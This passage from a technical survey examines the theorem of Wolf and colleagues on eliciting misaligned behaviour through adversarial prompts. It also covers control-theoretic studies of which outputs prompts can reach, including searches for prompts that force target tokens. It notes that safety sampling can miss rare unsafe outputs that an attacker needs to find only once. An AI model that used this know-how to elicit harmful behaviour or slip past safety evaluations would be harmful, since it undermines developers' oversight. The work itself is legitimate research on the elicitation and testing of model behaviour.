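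Wolf and colleagues note that one can restrict the framework to texts that fit in a model's context window. The horizon is then finite, $\alpha = p^N$ is positive, and the premises formally hold. But the theorem then promises almost nothing. After a run of bad sentences, $P_+$ writes another one with probability slightly below $p$, so $\beta = \log(1/p)$ is a valid choice. The guaranteed length becomes

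$$\frac{N\log\frac{1}{p} + \log\frac{4}{\epsilon}}{\log\frac{1}{p}} = N + \frac{\log(4/\epsilon)}{\log(1/p)}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the prompt would need $N + 0.8$ sentences, which would fill the horizon and leave no room for an answer. This is because each bad sentence multiplies the odds by about 100, but the starting odds contain a factor of 1/100 for every sentence in the horizon.

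Any model that gives positive probability to a run of $N$ bad sentences has a positive $\alpha$ over that horizon. The guarantee is useful only if $\log(1/\alpha)$ is well below $\beta N$, and nonzero probability does not ensure this condition.

### Models that respond in other ways

Suppose a model writes a bad sentence 1 percent of the time until its context contains one, and only good sentences after that. This model responds to its context, but in the opposite direction from the one the theorem requires. A prompt full of bad sentences raises its average score from 0.98 to 1.

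The persistence premise fails here. A persistently bad component would follow a first bad sentence with a second more than half the time, but texts with two bad sentences have probability zero, so the component can't have positive weight. An exact softmax rules out true zeros, so a more realistic version would still write a bad sentence 0.1 percent of the time after a bad context. The component's largest possible weight is then positive over any finite horizon, but its upper limit falls by a factor of 500 with each additional sentence.

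A model that fails the premises can still be unsafe. For example, a model might write a bad sentence 1 percent of the time after a good sentence or with no context, but 90 percent of the time after a bad one. A single bad sentence in the prompt is then enough to bring its average score down to −0.8. Yet this model has no persistently bad component with a fixed weight either. If the component writes only bad sentences, its largest possible weight falls by a tenth with each one. If it sometimes writes a good sentence, it must then return to bad behavior more than half the time, but the model does so only 1 percent of the time.

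The table compares these models with the earlier mixture of a rude and a polite writer. Each percentage is the probability that the next sentence is bad.

| Model | No prompt | After 1 bad sentence | After 2 | After 10 | Weight of a persistently bad component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 1% | 8% | 80% | 90% | 0.001 |
| Does not respond to context | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | none |
| Corrects itself | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | none |
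| Changes character | 1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | none |

An evaluator who only measured how often the unprompted model misbehaves could not tell the four apart.

### Distinguishability affects the length, not the existence

The result depends less on the remaining premise, that the two components keep producing different text. If they stop differing on text generated by $P_-$, then $P_+$ has started to generate the same bad text, and the model behaves badly whichever component has more weight.

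One can make this precise. Since $P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$, the log ratio of $P_-(s)$ to $P(s)$ never exceeds $\log(1/\alpha)$. Averaged over texts of $n$ sentences from $P_-$, this log ratio is a sum of KL divergences between $P_-$ and the whole model, one for each sentence. With $s_k$ for the first $k$ sentences of the text,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P_-}\Big[D_{KL}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\Big] \le \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

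The right-hand side does not grow with $n$, so at least one of the $n$ terms is no larger than $\log(1/\alpha)/n$. Pinsker's inequality implies that a small KL divergence gives a small difference between averages, so some prompt shorter than $n$ sentences brings the model's average score within $\sqrt{2\log(1/\alpha)/n}$ of the score of $P_-$. About $2\log(1/\alpha)/\epsilon^2$ sentences are therefore enough to come within $\epsilon$, with no assumption about distinguishability. For $\log(1/\alpha) = 30$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 6,000 sentences, compared with seven when $\beta$ is 5.

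Bounds of this form are common in the theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports an upper bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ on the error of a mixture with $N$ components after a context of length $\tau$. If the components have equal weights, $\alpha$ is $1/N$, so this bound equals $\log(1/\alpha)/\tau$, which is the same total error bound averaged over $\tau$ steps.

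The budget also covers divergences that shrink too fast for the relaxed theorem of Wolf and colleagues, which needs an exponent $\eta$ below 1. At $\eta = 1$, the evidence grows without limit, but only like $\beta \log n$, and the number of sentences needed rises from seven to about 840. For $\eta = 2$ and $\beta = 5$, the guaranteed evidence never exceeds about 8.2, below the 30 needed to overcome the starting odds. The argument from shifting odds then fails, but the budget argument still applies, because $P_+$ can come to resemble $P_-$.

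Similarly, in the Llama 2 experiment, Wolf and colleagues point out that the ill-behaved model and the chat model are not distinguishable under their definition. The divergence between the two models fades on long prompts because the chat model has become misaligned.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

Whether a model satisfies the premises also depends on how one scores its text. Wolf and colleagues score only the first sentence of an answer, and note that the next sentence can be good or bad depending on the length of the prompt. Under this rule, an answer with a bad first sentence counts as misaligned even if later sentences retract it. Dangerous instructions would count as aligned if each sentence were harmless on its own.

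Scoring paragraphs would address both problems, but it could reverse the conclusion about a model. Suppose the model that writes bad sentences 1 percent of the time regardless of context writes paragraphs of a hundred sentences. If one bad sentence makes the whole paragraph bad, 63 percent of its paragraphs are bad. Its average score without any prompt is then −0.27, which makes the entire model a persistently bad component with $\gamma = -0.27$. If a paragraph's score is instead the average over its sentences, the model still scores 0.98, and no prompt can change that. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviors are hard to define and that scores can vary with the size of the text unit, but their proofs take the scoring function as given.

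### Whether trained models resemble mixtures

A persistently bad component could come from training documents that keep one character from beginning to end. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) bases its theory of in-context learning on such documents. To predict the next token in a coherent document, a model has to infer a hidden "concept" that the whole document shares. Given a prompt made of examples, it infers the concept the examples share. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, on a small artificial dataset called GINC. Its documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unobserved states and emit symbols. Both types of network learned from examples in their prompts.

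In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model can learn tasks efficiently from its prompt if its pretraining distribution is a mixture of latent tasks. In their analysis, the prompt mostly identifies a task that the model has already learned. The proof of the misalignment theorem follows this framework but drops its assumption that parts of the text are approximately independent.

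Both results assume that the training text is a mixture, so neither can show that ordinary text is one, and much of it probably isn't. A forum thread moves between hostile and friendly speakers, and a news report may quote a threat and then condemn it. A model that learned such patterns well would resemble the model that changes character, or even the one that corrects itself.

Experiments partly support the mixture picture. When Arora and colleagues trained small models on GINC text drawn equally from five sources, the Bayesian curve they fitted gave the sources roughly equal prior weights, although the fitting procedure did not require this. When they fine-tuned on one source, the prior weights shifted abruptly, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this shift. In the theorem's terms, the same amount of fine-tuning lowers $\alpha$ less in a larger model.

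Two other observations by Arora and colleagues fit the theorem less well. As they continued direct preference optimization, the Bayesian curve and all three alternatives described the small models' behavior less and less accurately. This matters because the theorem is mainly applied to models after preference training. With real language models, predictions often deteriorated near the end of the context window, so the researchers discarded the last tenth of each window. An exact mixture of fixed tasks should not get worse at a behavior when given more examples of it.

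Bigelow and colleagues used a model with two concepts, a target persona and everything else, which is close to the theorem's two components. The model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. The researchers also tested models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and a task without personas that swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. But they chose behaviors whose probability they expected to rise to nearly 100 percent within 128 examples. The results therefore describe how an elicitable behavior emerges, and can't show that every rare behavior is elicitable.

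*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) provides the most direct evidence against a Bayesian account. The experiments use data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian who starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and then sees seven heads in ten tosses, gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. The hundredth toss gets the same 2/3, because imagining the tosses in between adds no information. This is the martingale property. To test for it, one has a language model generate the missing observations many times and checks whether its average prediction changes.

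In three experiments on synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property in some settings. Short generated sequences were mostly consistent with it, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, at least on data of this type.

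The drift does not refute the theorem's premise, because the theorem allows mixtures whose components depend on order and history. By a result of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a distribution over endless sequences that ignores their order must be a mixture of independent sequences. The drift therefore rules out mixtures whose components treat every observation as independent, like the rude and polite writers in the example above. Xie and colleagues found that even models trained on a true mixture of hidden Markov models were sensitive to the order of examples. Drift would undermine the theorem if it moved a model steadily away from bad behavior as the text got longer, because $\alpha$ would then shrink with the horizon. The experiments did not test harmful behavior, so they do not show whether this happens.

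*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a language model picks the single most probable concept, rather than averaging over concepts, and continues as if that concept were certain. The good concept would then control every output until the prompt made the bad one more probable, and then the behavior would switch all at once. In such a model, a behavior could have essentially no probability without a prompt and still be easy to elicit, so nonzero probability would be unnecessary for elicitation as well as insufficient.

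In their appendices, Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture premise by noting that the training data comes from different sources, but this does not show that any component stays bad. Their attempt to derive the components from Llama's hidden states covers only one token and can produce negative probabilities. It splits each logit into a good and a bad part and gives token $i$ a bad share proportional to $e^{x_i} - 1$, where $x_i$ is the bad part, so the share is negative whenever $x_i$ is. Adding the same constant to every $x_i$ can fix the sign without changing the model's output, but it also changes the weight of the bad component, so that weight is partly arbitrary.

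Wolf and colleagues fitted a line to the falling divergence in the Llama 2 experiment and took its starting height $h$ as an estimate of $\log(1/\alpha)$. The line reaches zero after three sentences, so the divergences at successive sentences add up to about $h + \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}h = 2h$. In an exact mixture, the budget inequality limits this total to $\log(1/\alpha)$. If the ill-behaved model were a component of the chat model, its weight could therefore be at most about the square of the weight they estimated. The measurements may understate the total, because the continuations were only eight tokens long.

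Wolf and colleagues caution that their values are approximate, and they leave open for future work whether real models decompose this way. One could test a candidate component by continuing the sum over hundreds of sentences. If the total levels off, the data are consistent with a fixed $\alpha$. If it keeps growing in proportion to the text's length, the candidate is not a component of the model with any fixed weight.

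## Reachable sets of outputs and how they are measured

The misalignment theorem assumes that a model splits into lasting components, and nobody has shown that trained models do. With control theory, researchers can study which outputs some input can produce without making this assumption. They can do this experimentally, either by searching for prompts that produce a chosen output or by sampling many prompts and recording the outputs.

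### A language model as a controlled system

Control theory describes a system by its state, an input that a controller chooses, a transition rule that produces the next state, and a readout, which is the part of the state that the controller cares about. Bhargava and colleagues fit a language model into this scheme:

- The state is the whole context so far, a token sequence of any length.
- The control input at each step is either one token or nothing.
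- The transition appends the controller's token to the context. If the controller supplies nothing, the model generates a token and appends that instead.
- The readout is the last $r$ tokens of the context.

Unlike the systems that engineers usually study, a language model has a state that grows with every step, and the controller and the model take turns writing to it. In a heated room, the state is a single temperature, and the room loses heat while the heater is running.

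To measure reachability, Bhargava and colleagues use a simpler arrangement. They put a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens in front of a fixed starting context $x_0$, and the model continues the text by greedy decoding. The reachable output set for this prompt length is

$$R_y^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{the greedy continuation of } u\,x_0 \text{ begins with } y \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \,\}$$

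Without the limit $k$, this becomes the reachable output set $R_y(x_0)$. A model is output controllable if, for every starting context $x_0$, $R_y(x_0)$ contains every finite token sequence. A single unargmaxable token, like d in the toy model, is enough to violate this condition, because no string containing that token is reachable.

Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a statistical version that an experiment can estimate. Let $D$ be a dataset of pairs, each consisting of a starting context and a target output. The model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable with respect to $D$ if

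$$\Pr_{(x_0,\,y)\sim D}\big[\,y \notin R_y^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

$\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the share of targets that no prompt of up to $k$ tokens can reach. Its smallest possible value depends on the dataset. The toy model reaches only a and b, so with one-token prompts, the smallest possible $\epsilon$ is 1/2 if targets are drawn evenly from all four tokens and zero if they are drawn only from a and b.

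### Whether to restrict the targets to meaningful text

Soatto and colleagues instead define the state as the last $C$ tokens, where $C$ is the context window length, so the oldest token drops out whenever a new one arrives. They also keep the randomness of sampling, which gives almost any sentence a small probability of appearing, so they call a model controllable only if it reaches its targets almost surely.

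They leave gibberish out because it makes up almost all token sequences, and a well-trained model concentrates its probability on the tiny remainder. They also argue that a model fed gibberish operates outside its training distribution, where nobody can predict what it will reach. Bhargava and colleagues object that this excludes the unusual inputs and outputs that matter in practice, and they allow every token sequence as prompt and as target. Allowing every sequence is better for studying security, since an attacker has no reason to write natural sentences. Excluding gibberish makes more sense for predicting where ordinary conversations can lead.

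The probabilistic definition also limits how many sentences a user can reach. Under any one prompt, at most $1/\theta$ sentences can have probability $\theta$ or more. In the initial definition by Soatto and colleagues, the user chooses only the first token, and each token can lead to at most one sentence with probability above one half. A vocabulary of ten thousand tokens therefore gives near-certain control over at most ten thousand sentences. Soatto and colleagues then let the user write part of a sentence or take turns in a conversation. They also consider meanings as targets, defining a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. A meaning is easier to reach than a single sentence because the probabilities of its equivalent sentences add up.

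Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on how the model maps one context to the next. They prove a necessary condition and a sufficient one for control of the last $\ell$ tokens in a conversation where user and model alternate, one token each. The necessary condition is that, for any last $\ell-2$ tokens of the context and any target token, some choice of the earlier tokens makes the model produce the target. The much stricter sufficient condition is that, with all other tokens fixed, trying every possible token at one particular position makes the model produce each token in the vocabulary exactly once. Trained models can hardly satisfy this, since swapping one adjective for another in a long text often leaves the most probable next token unchanged.

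Soatto and colleagues postulate that a well-trained model's map between contexts is surjective, and that its map between meanings is in effect one-to-one. They call this postulate "the most fragile element" of their analysis, because testing it would take searches far beyond what is feasible. Their argument shows how controllability could follow from these properties, but gives little evidence that trained models have them.

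### Searching for prompts that produce one token

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, which have 7 or 40 billion parameters. They started with passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage, they chose one target token and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's most probable next token.

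They chose the targets in three ways. The token that follows in the article is an easy target, and a model often predicts it with no prompt. The 75 tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability are harder on average. In the hardest test, they drew the target uniformly from the vocabulary, so most targets make no sense as a continuation.

| Target | Model | Pairs tested | Reached with up to 10 tokens |
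|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | Falcon-7b | 5,000 | 97.16% |
| True next token | Llama-7b | 5,000 | 98.64% |
| True next token | Falcon-40b | 500 | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-7b | 1,875 | 89.39% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Llama-7b | 1,875 | 85.49% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | Falcon-40b | 750 | 85.71% |
| Any token, drawn uniformly | Falcon-7b | 616 | 46.43% |

The pairs for the 75 most likely tokens come from only 25 passages, or 10 for Falcon-40b, so those percentages are less certain than they would be if each pair came from a different passage.

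Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the uniformly drawn targets that the search reached, the required prompt length hardly depended on the token's initial rank. Initial probability was also a poor predictor of prompt length in the other tests, although tokens that were already likely never needed a long prompt. In the misalignment theorem, by contrast, a rarer component needs a longer prompt, but the two results are compatible because the theorem concerns behavior that persists over a whole text and gives only an upper limit on prompt length.

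The share of unreached targets fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale as the permitted prompt length grew, so each added token removed a similar fraction of the remaining unreached targets. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

A successful search proves that the target is reachable, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it isn't. For prompts of four or more tokens, the search tried at most about 26,000 candidates at each length, while Falcon has about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts. Even for one-token prompts, where the program tries the entire vocabulary, a failure isn't quite conclusive, because the program keeps only the prompt that gives the target the highest probability. If that prompt gives the target 45 percent and another token 50 percent, the search fails. A different prompt might give the target only 30 percent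 but every other token less, which would make the target the most likely token.

The measured percentages are therefore lower bounds. At least 46.43 percent of the uniformly drawn targets are reachable on Falcon-7b, and the true figure could be as high as 100 percent. Only a proof can show that an output is unreachable. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) likewise describes optimized prompts as giving lower bounds on the reachable set and theory as giving upper bounds for self-attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

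### Longer targets

Reaching a long string is harder than reaching one token, because each token in the string must be the model's most likely next token. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one continuation, so from a given starting context no model can reach more strings of a given length than there are prompts. With Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most one in 65,535 of all eleven-token strings. Each further token in the target divides this fraction by 65,536.

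The limit applies to the set of all strings, nearly all of which are gibberish, so it leaves open whether a model can reach most strings that someone would want. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) compares targets taken from books with targets made of random tokens. Its experiments use soft prompts, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors that replace token embeddings and need not correspond to any text. The researchers optimized $m$ such vectors until greedy decoding reproduced a target of $n$ tokens exactly or the attempt failed. They tested 20 strings for each combination of $m$ and $n$.

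For a fixed number of vectors, the paper predicts that the success rate stays high up to some target length and then falls exponentially. With the same number of vectors, book passages remained reachable at greater lengths than random strings. Twenty strings are too few to follow an exponential decline very far, because even if all twenty attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

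Results for soft prompts don't carry over directly to text prompts. Every text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt of the same length, so soft prompts can reach at least every output that text prompts can. An output reached with a soft prompt may therefore be unreachable with text. If optimization fails to find a soft prompt that works, a text prompt might still work, because the optimization may have missed a solution.

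### Dialogue as a control process

Users often care more about a property of the answer, such as its length or tone, than about its exact wording. Cheng and colleagues designed GenCtrl to estimate which values of such a property a user can obtain. In GenCtrl, one time step is a full turn of a conversation. The state begins as an opening text and then consists of the model's replies. The control inputs are the user's messages, and the readout is a score for the latest reply.

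In their main task, the user asks for a story with a formality level drawn at random between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scores the reply's formality. If the score is off, the model receives an automatic message that its answer was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured values. The conversation lasts up to five turns. *When control meets large language models* classes a prompt fixed in advance as open-loop control. This task is closed-loop because each new message depends on the last measurement.

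The algorithm starts from one opening text, runs $m$ conversations with randomly drawn requests, and uses the final scores to estimate the reachable set. It repeats this for $q$ different openings and estimates the controllable set as the scores that appear in all $q$ sets.

A model that produces text can attain only countably many scores, so asking whether it reaches exactly 0.3333 makes little sense. Cheng and colleagues accept scores within a tolerance and divide the range into bins. Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for a statement that holds with a chosen confidence and up to a chosen error. It has six parameters:

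| Symbol | Meaning | Value for formality |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | How far a score may lie from the target and still count | 0.1 |
| $N$ | Number of bins | 10 |
| $p$ | Smallest share of conversations that must land in a bin for it to matter | 0.05 |
| $\delta$ | Permitted probability that the estimate fails its guarantee | 0.05 |
| $\alpha$ | Share of openings from which a controllable value may be unreachable | 0.1 |
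| $\epsilon$ | Permitted weight of values wrongly included in the controllable set | 0.05 |

For a single opening, the estimate contains every bin with probability at least $p$, with confidence $1-\delta$, if

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

One conversation misses a given bin of this kind with probability at most $1-p$, so all $m$ miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. Since there are at most $N$ such bins, the probability of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula. The proof assumes nothing about the model's internals.

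With the values in the table, 104 conversations are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 10,000 responses to approximate the true distribution and ran the algorithm 200 times. The guarantee held, and about 40 conversations would have sufficed. Rare outcomes cost far more. In an example about toxicity with eight bins, $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 5,073 samples. (The paper gives 2,204, apparently because it mixes base-10 and natural logarithms.)

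### Where the guarantee for several openings falls short

The second theorem gives the number of openings:

$$q \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\delta_C$ is the part of the permitted failure probability that comes from sampling too few openings. If a value is reachable from less than a share $1-\alpha$ of openings, the probability that $q$ random openings all reach it should be below $(1-\alpha)^q$, so the intersection should remove it. For the formality task, this gives roughly 60 openings with 200 conversations each, or about 12,000 conversations per model.

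The theorem covers only values that the estimate wrongly includes. When $\alpha$ is above zero, the method can also wrongly drop values, although Cheng and colleagues say it never does. Suppose the model can reach some formality score from 95 percent of openings. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the score belongs to the controllable set. But the algorithm keeps it only if the model can reach it from all 60 sampled openings, which happens in about 5 percent of runs. A value may therefore be missing from the estimated set because the model could not reach it from one or two of the sampled openings.

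The limit on wrongly included values is also flawed, because its proof treats each estimated reachable set as exact when the set can contain bins with probability below $p$. For example, a score might occur in 6 percent of conversations from four in five openings and in 4 percent from the rest. It is outside the true controllable set, because 4 percent is below the 5 percent threshold, yet it would appear in all 60 estimates more than 99 percent of the time. This error is less serious, since the score does occur from every opening.

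### How controllable small models turned out to be

Cheng and colleagues compared SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on four text tasks: controlling formality, writing a string of one to ten characters, writing a sentence with a given average word length, and writing an even or odd number. Another language model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to the task, so they did not push against the request as an aligning prompt does in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. The table shows how much of the range the estimated controllable set covered after five turns when the first message included five worked examples.

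| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| String length, 1 to 10 | lower than Gemma | lower than Gemma | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

No model covered the full range on every task, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Qwen covered the whole formality range but only 7 percent of the word lengths. When asked for long words, it often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." The researchers conclude from such results that controllability is fragile. Sampling the models' answers at random instead of using greedy decoding did not change the overall pattern.

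Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole formality range within five turns. For Qwen and Gemma, five examples and a single turn gave more coverage than five turns of feedback without examples, but the opposite was true of SmolLM. When Qwen was asked for a formality of 25.65 percent, one correction moved its score from 12.27 to 25.24, but feedback also led to overshooting. Asked for 96.31 percent, Qwen scored above 99.6 four times in a row and ended by repeating an earlier sentence word for word. Those answers still count as reaching the target because the tolerance is ten percentage points.

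Larger models did better. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality range when prompts contained no examples grew up to the largest size. (The paper's text gives the length of these conversations as five turns, but a figure caption gives it as one.) The match between requested and actual formality improved mainly among the smaller models and leveled off at about 4 billion parameters. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. For string length, most of the improvement came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, while performance on word length jumped at 4 billion. As The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* points out, the study included no frontier models, so it gives little indication of how the largest systems would perform.

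Coverage differs from calibration, which is how closely the model follows each request. The same researchers tested image generators and found two that covered the full range of color saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a particular saturation had little effect. With random sampling, a language model could cover a range without responding to the user. For example, a model that ignored every request and wrote even and odd numbers equally often would have both in its reachable set from every opening.

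A model can also follow requests well and still fail to be controllable. SmolLM answered requests for even or odd numbers with high average accuracy, but it failed from some openings. The algorithm drops any value that even one opening fails to reach, so SmolLM could have succeeded from nearly all openings and still received the same result. The Decoder reports that SmolLM "fails completely" at this task, which confuses incomplete control with an inability to answer.

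### Sampled requests and the best possible prompt

GenCtrl and the prompt searches estimate different sets. Bhargava and colleagues count an output as reachable if a single prompt produces it, however strange or rare that prompt is. In GenCtrl, Cheng and colleagues look for values produced by a reasonable share of requests drawn from a distribution chosen in advance. In the formality task, the requests are identical except for the number. Failing to reach a value shows that this wording rarely works, but another wording might. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input does reach the extreme formality scores, and they note that their guarantees do not transfer to a different distribution of inputs.

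The difference matters most for rare harmful outputs. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, to keep the number of samples manageable. With $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 3,688 prompts. If none of them produced an unsafe answer, a developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand prompts of the same kind would. This is useful information about ordinary users, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If one prompt in a million produced the unsafe answer, a test of this size would miss it more than 99 percent of the time.

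## Which internal states a prompt can produce

Unlike a failed search, a proof can rule out an output, for instance by showing that no prompt leads to a hidden state that produces it. Two theorems about hidden states seem to contradict each other, but both can be true of the same model because they allow different kinds of input. According to one, a transformer can reach every state. According to the other, prompts almost never reach the states that researchers create by steering.

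### From token vectors to the last hidden state

A transformer keeps one vector for each token in the context. Each vector starts as the token's embedding, usually combined with positional information, and a stack of blocks then updates it. Each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. This addition is called the residual connection, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. After the last block, the vector at the last position is the hidden state $h$ of the earlier sections, and the output layer computes the logits from it.

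Each block has two components. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the inner product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in the key. The attention output at $i$ is a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. In language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The second component is a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

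In most current models, both components work on a normalized copy of the residual stream, in which every vector has about the same length. This design is called Pre-LayerNorm, and the surjectivity theorem below depends on it.

### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on what a prompt can do to a single attention layer. The layer receives $m$ imposed vectors, which the prompter cannot change, and $k$ control vectors, which the prompter chooses freely up to a maximum length $M_u$. The target is a particular output at the imposed positions. Let $y_i$ be the output at imposed position $i$ when there are no control vectors, and let $y_{i,\perp}$ be the part of it that is orthogonal to the target. The target is unreachable if, at any imposed position,

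$$\|y_{i,\perp}\| > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

Here $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, which limit how much each matrix can stretch a vector. $M_x$ is the length of the longest imposed vector. The number $g_i$ is the sum of the exponentials of the scores that position $i$ gives to the imposed positions. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the mixture weight in the misalignment theorem.)

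The proof splits the output at position $i$ into a contribution from the imposed vectors and one from the control vectors. Both have the same positive denominator, the sum of all the exponentials, so the proof only needs to compare the numerators. The imposed numerator is $g_i y_i$, because control vectors don't change the scores among the imposed positions. The control numerator is a sum of $k$ terms, each an exponential of at most $e^{\alpha}$ times a value vector of length at most $\sigma_v M_u$. To produce the target exactly, the control vectors must cancel the part of the imposed numerator orthogonal to the target. They can't do this if $g_i\|y_{i,\perp}\|$ is greater than $k e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u$, and dividing by $g_i$ gives the theorem.

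For example, suppose the imposed text consists of ten copies of one vector $x$ of length 1, all three weight matrices are the identity, and control vectors have length at most 1. Each imposed position gives each of the ten copies a score of $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, which is also the value of $\alpha$. So $g_i = 10e^{\alpha}$, the exponentials cancel, and $\gamma_i = 0.1$. Without control, the output is the average of the ten copies, which is $x$. If the target is orthogonal to $x$, the orthogonal part has length 1, and the theorem rules the target out whenever $1 > 0.1k$, so the prompter needs at least ten control vectors.

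Ten control vectors are not enough to cancel $x$. The theorem uses the largest possible exponential, $e^{\alpha}$, for every control vector, but only a vector pointing in the same direction as $x$ has that exponential. A vector that cancels $x$ must point in the opposite direction, so its exponential is only $e^{-\alpha}$. Cancellation therefore takes at least $10e^{2\alpha}$ control vectors, or 13 in 64 dimensions.

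The theorem also doesn't cover some unreachable targets. In this example, the target $100x$ is unreachable because an average of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1. But the theorem's condition never applies to it, because the uncontrolled output has no part orthogonal to $100x$.

With $m$ identical imposed vectors instead of ten, $\gamma_i$ is $1/m$, and the minimum number of control vectors grows in proportion to the length of the imposed text. Wolf and colleagues' bound for aligning prompts grows in the same way with the length of the standing instructions, but it is an upper limit on prompt length rather than a lower one. The strength of the lower limit depends on the weights. If the ten imposed positions gave each other scores near zero while $\alpha$ was 10, $\gamma_i$ would be above 2,000, and the theorem would rule out nothing in the example. $\gamma$ also contains $M_u$, the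 cap on the size of the control vectors, although Bhargava and colleagues remark that it depends only on the imposed text. Without a cap, the theorem gives no limit.

The theorem covers one attention layer and leaves out the residual connection and the MLP. In deeper layers, the prompt has already changed the vectors at the imposed positions, so the result as it stands applies only to the first layer. The paper lists the extension to complete transformer blocks as an open problem. The theorem allows continuous control vectors, which makes the result stronger, because if no vector up to a certain norm can reach a target, no token embedding up to that norm can either.

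### Blocks that can produce every output

Jiang and Haghtalab reach nearly the opposite conclusion for complete transformers, which they find are almost always surjective. This means that for all weights except a set of zero volume, the network can produce every output except a set of zero volume.

Their main theorem needs neither exception. It concerns any continuous map $f$ that has a residual connection and Pre-LayerNorm, so that the block computes

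$$g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x))$$

where LN is the normalization. For every target $y$, some input $x$ gives $g(x) = y$.

In one dimension, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. Normalized inputs stay within a bounded region, so the values of $f$ stay between $-M$ and $M$ for some $M$. The sum is below $y$ at $x = y - M - 1$ and above $y$ at $x = y + M + 1$. Since the sum is continuous, it equals $y$ somewhere in between.

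In more dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that every continuous map from a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself. An input $x$ reaches the target $y$ if $x = y - f(\text{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side always lies within distance $M$ of $y$, so it maps the closed ball of radius $M$ around $y$ into itself. By the theorem, some $x$ in this ball satisfies the equation, and this $x$ is the required input.

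The same argument works for a sequence of vectors. A chain of surjective maps is surjective, so a stack of standard transformer blocks can produce any sequence of final vectors from some sequence of input vectors. This holds even if every weight in the blocks is zero, because each block then copies its input. Surjectivity therefore doesn't indicate that a model can do anything useful, as the paper acknowledges.

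The table lists the paper's results for different components.

| Component | Can it produce every output? |
|---|---|
| Any continuous map with a residual connection and Pre-LayerNorm | Yes |
| Stack of transformer blocks with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes |
| Retention, a form of attention without exponentials | Almost always |
| Attention by itself | Not almost always |
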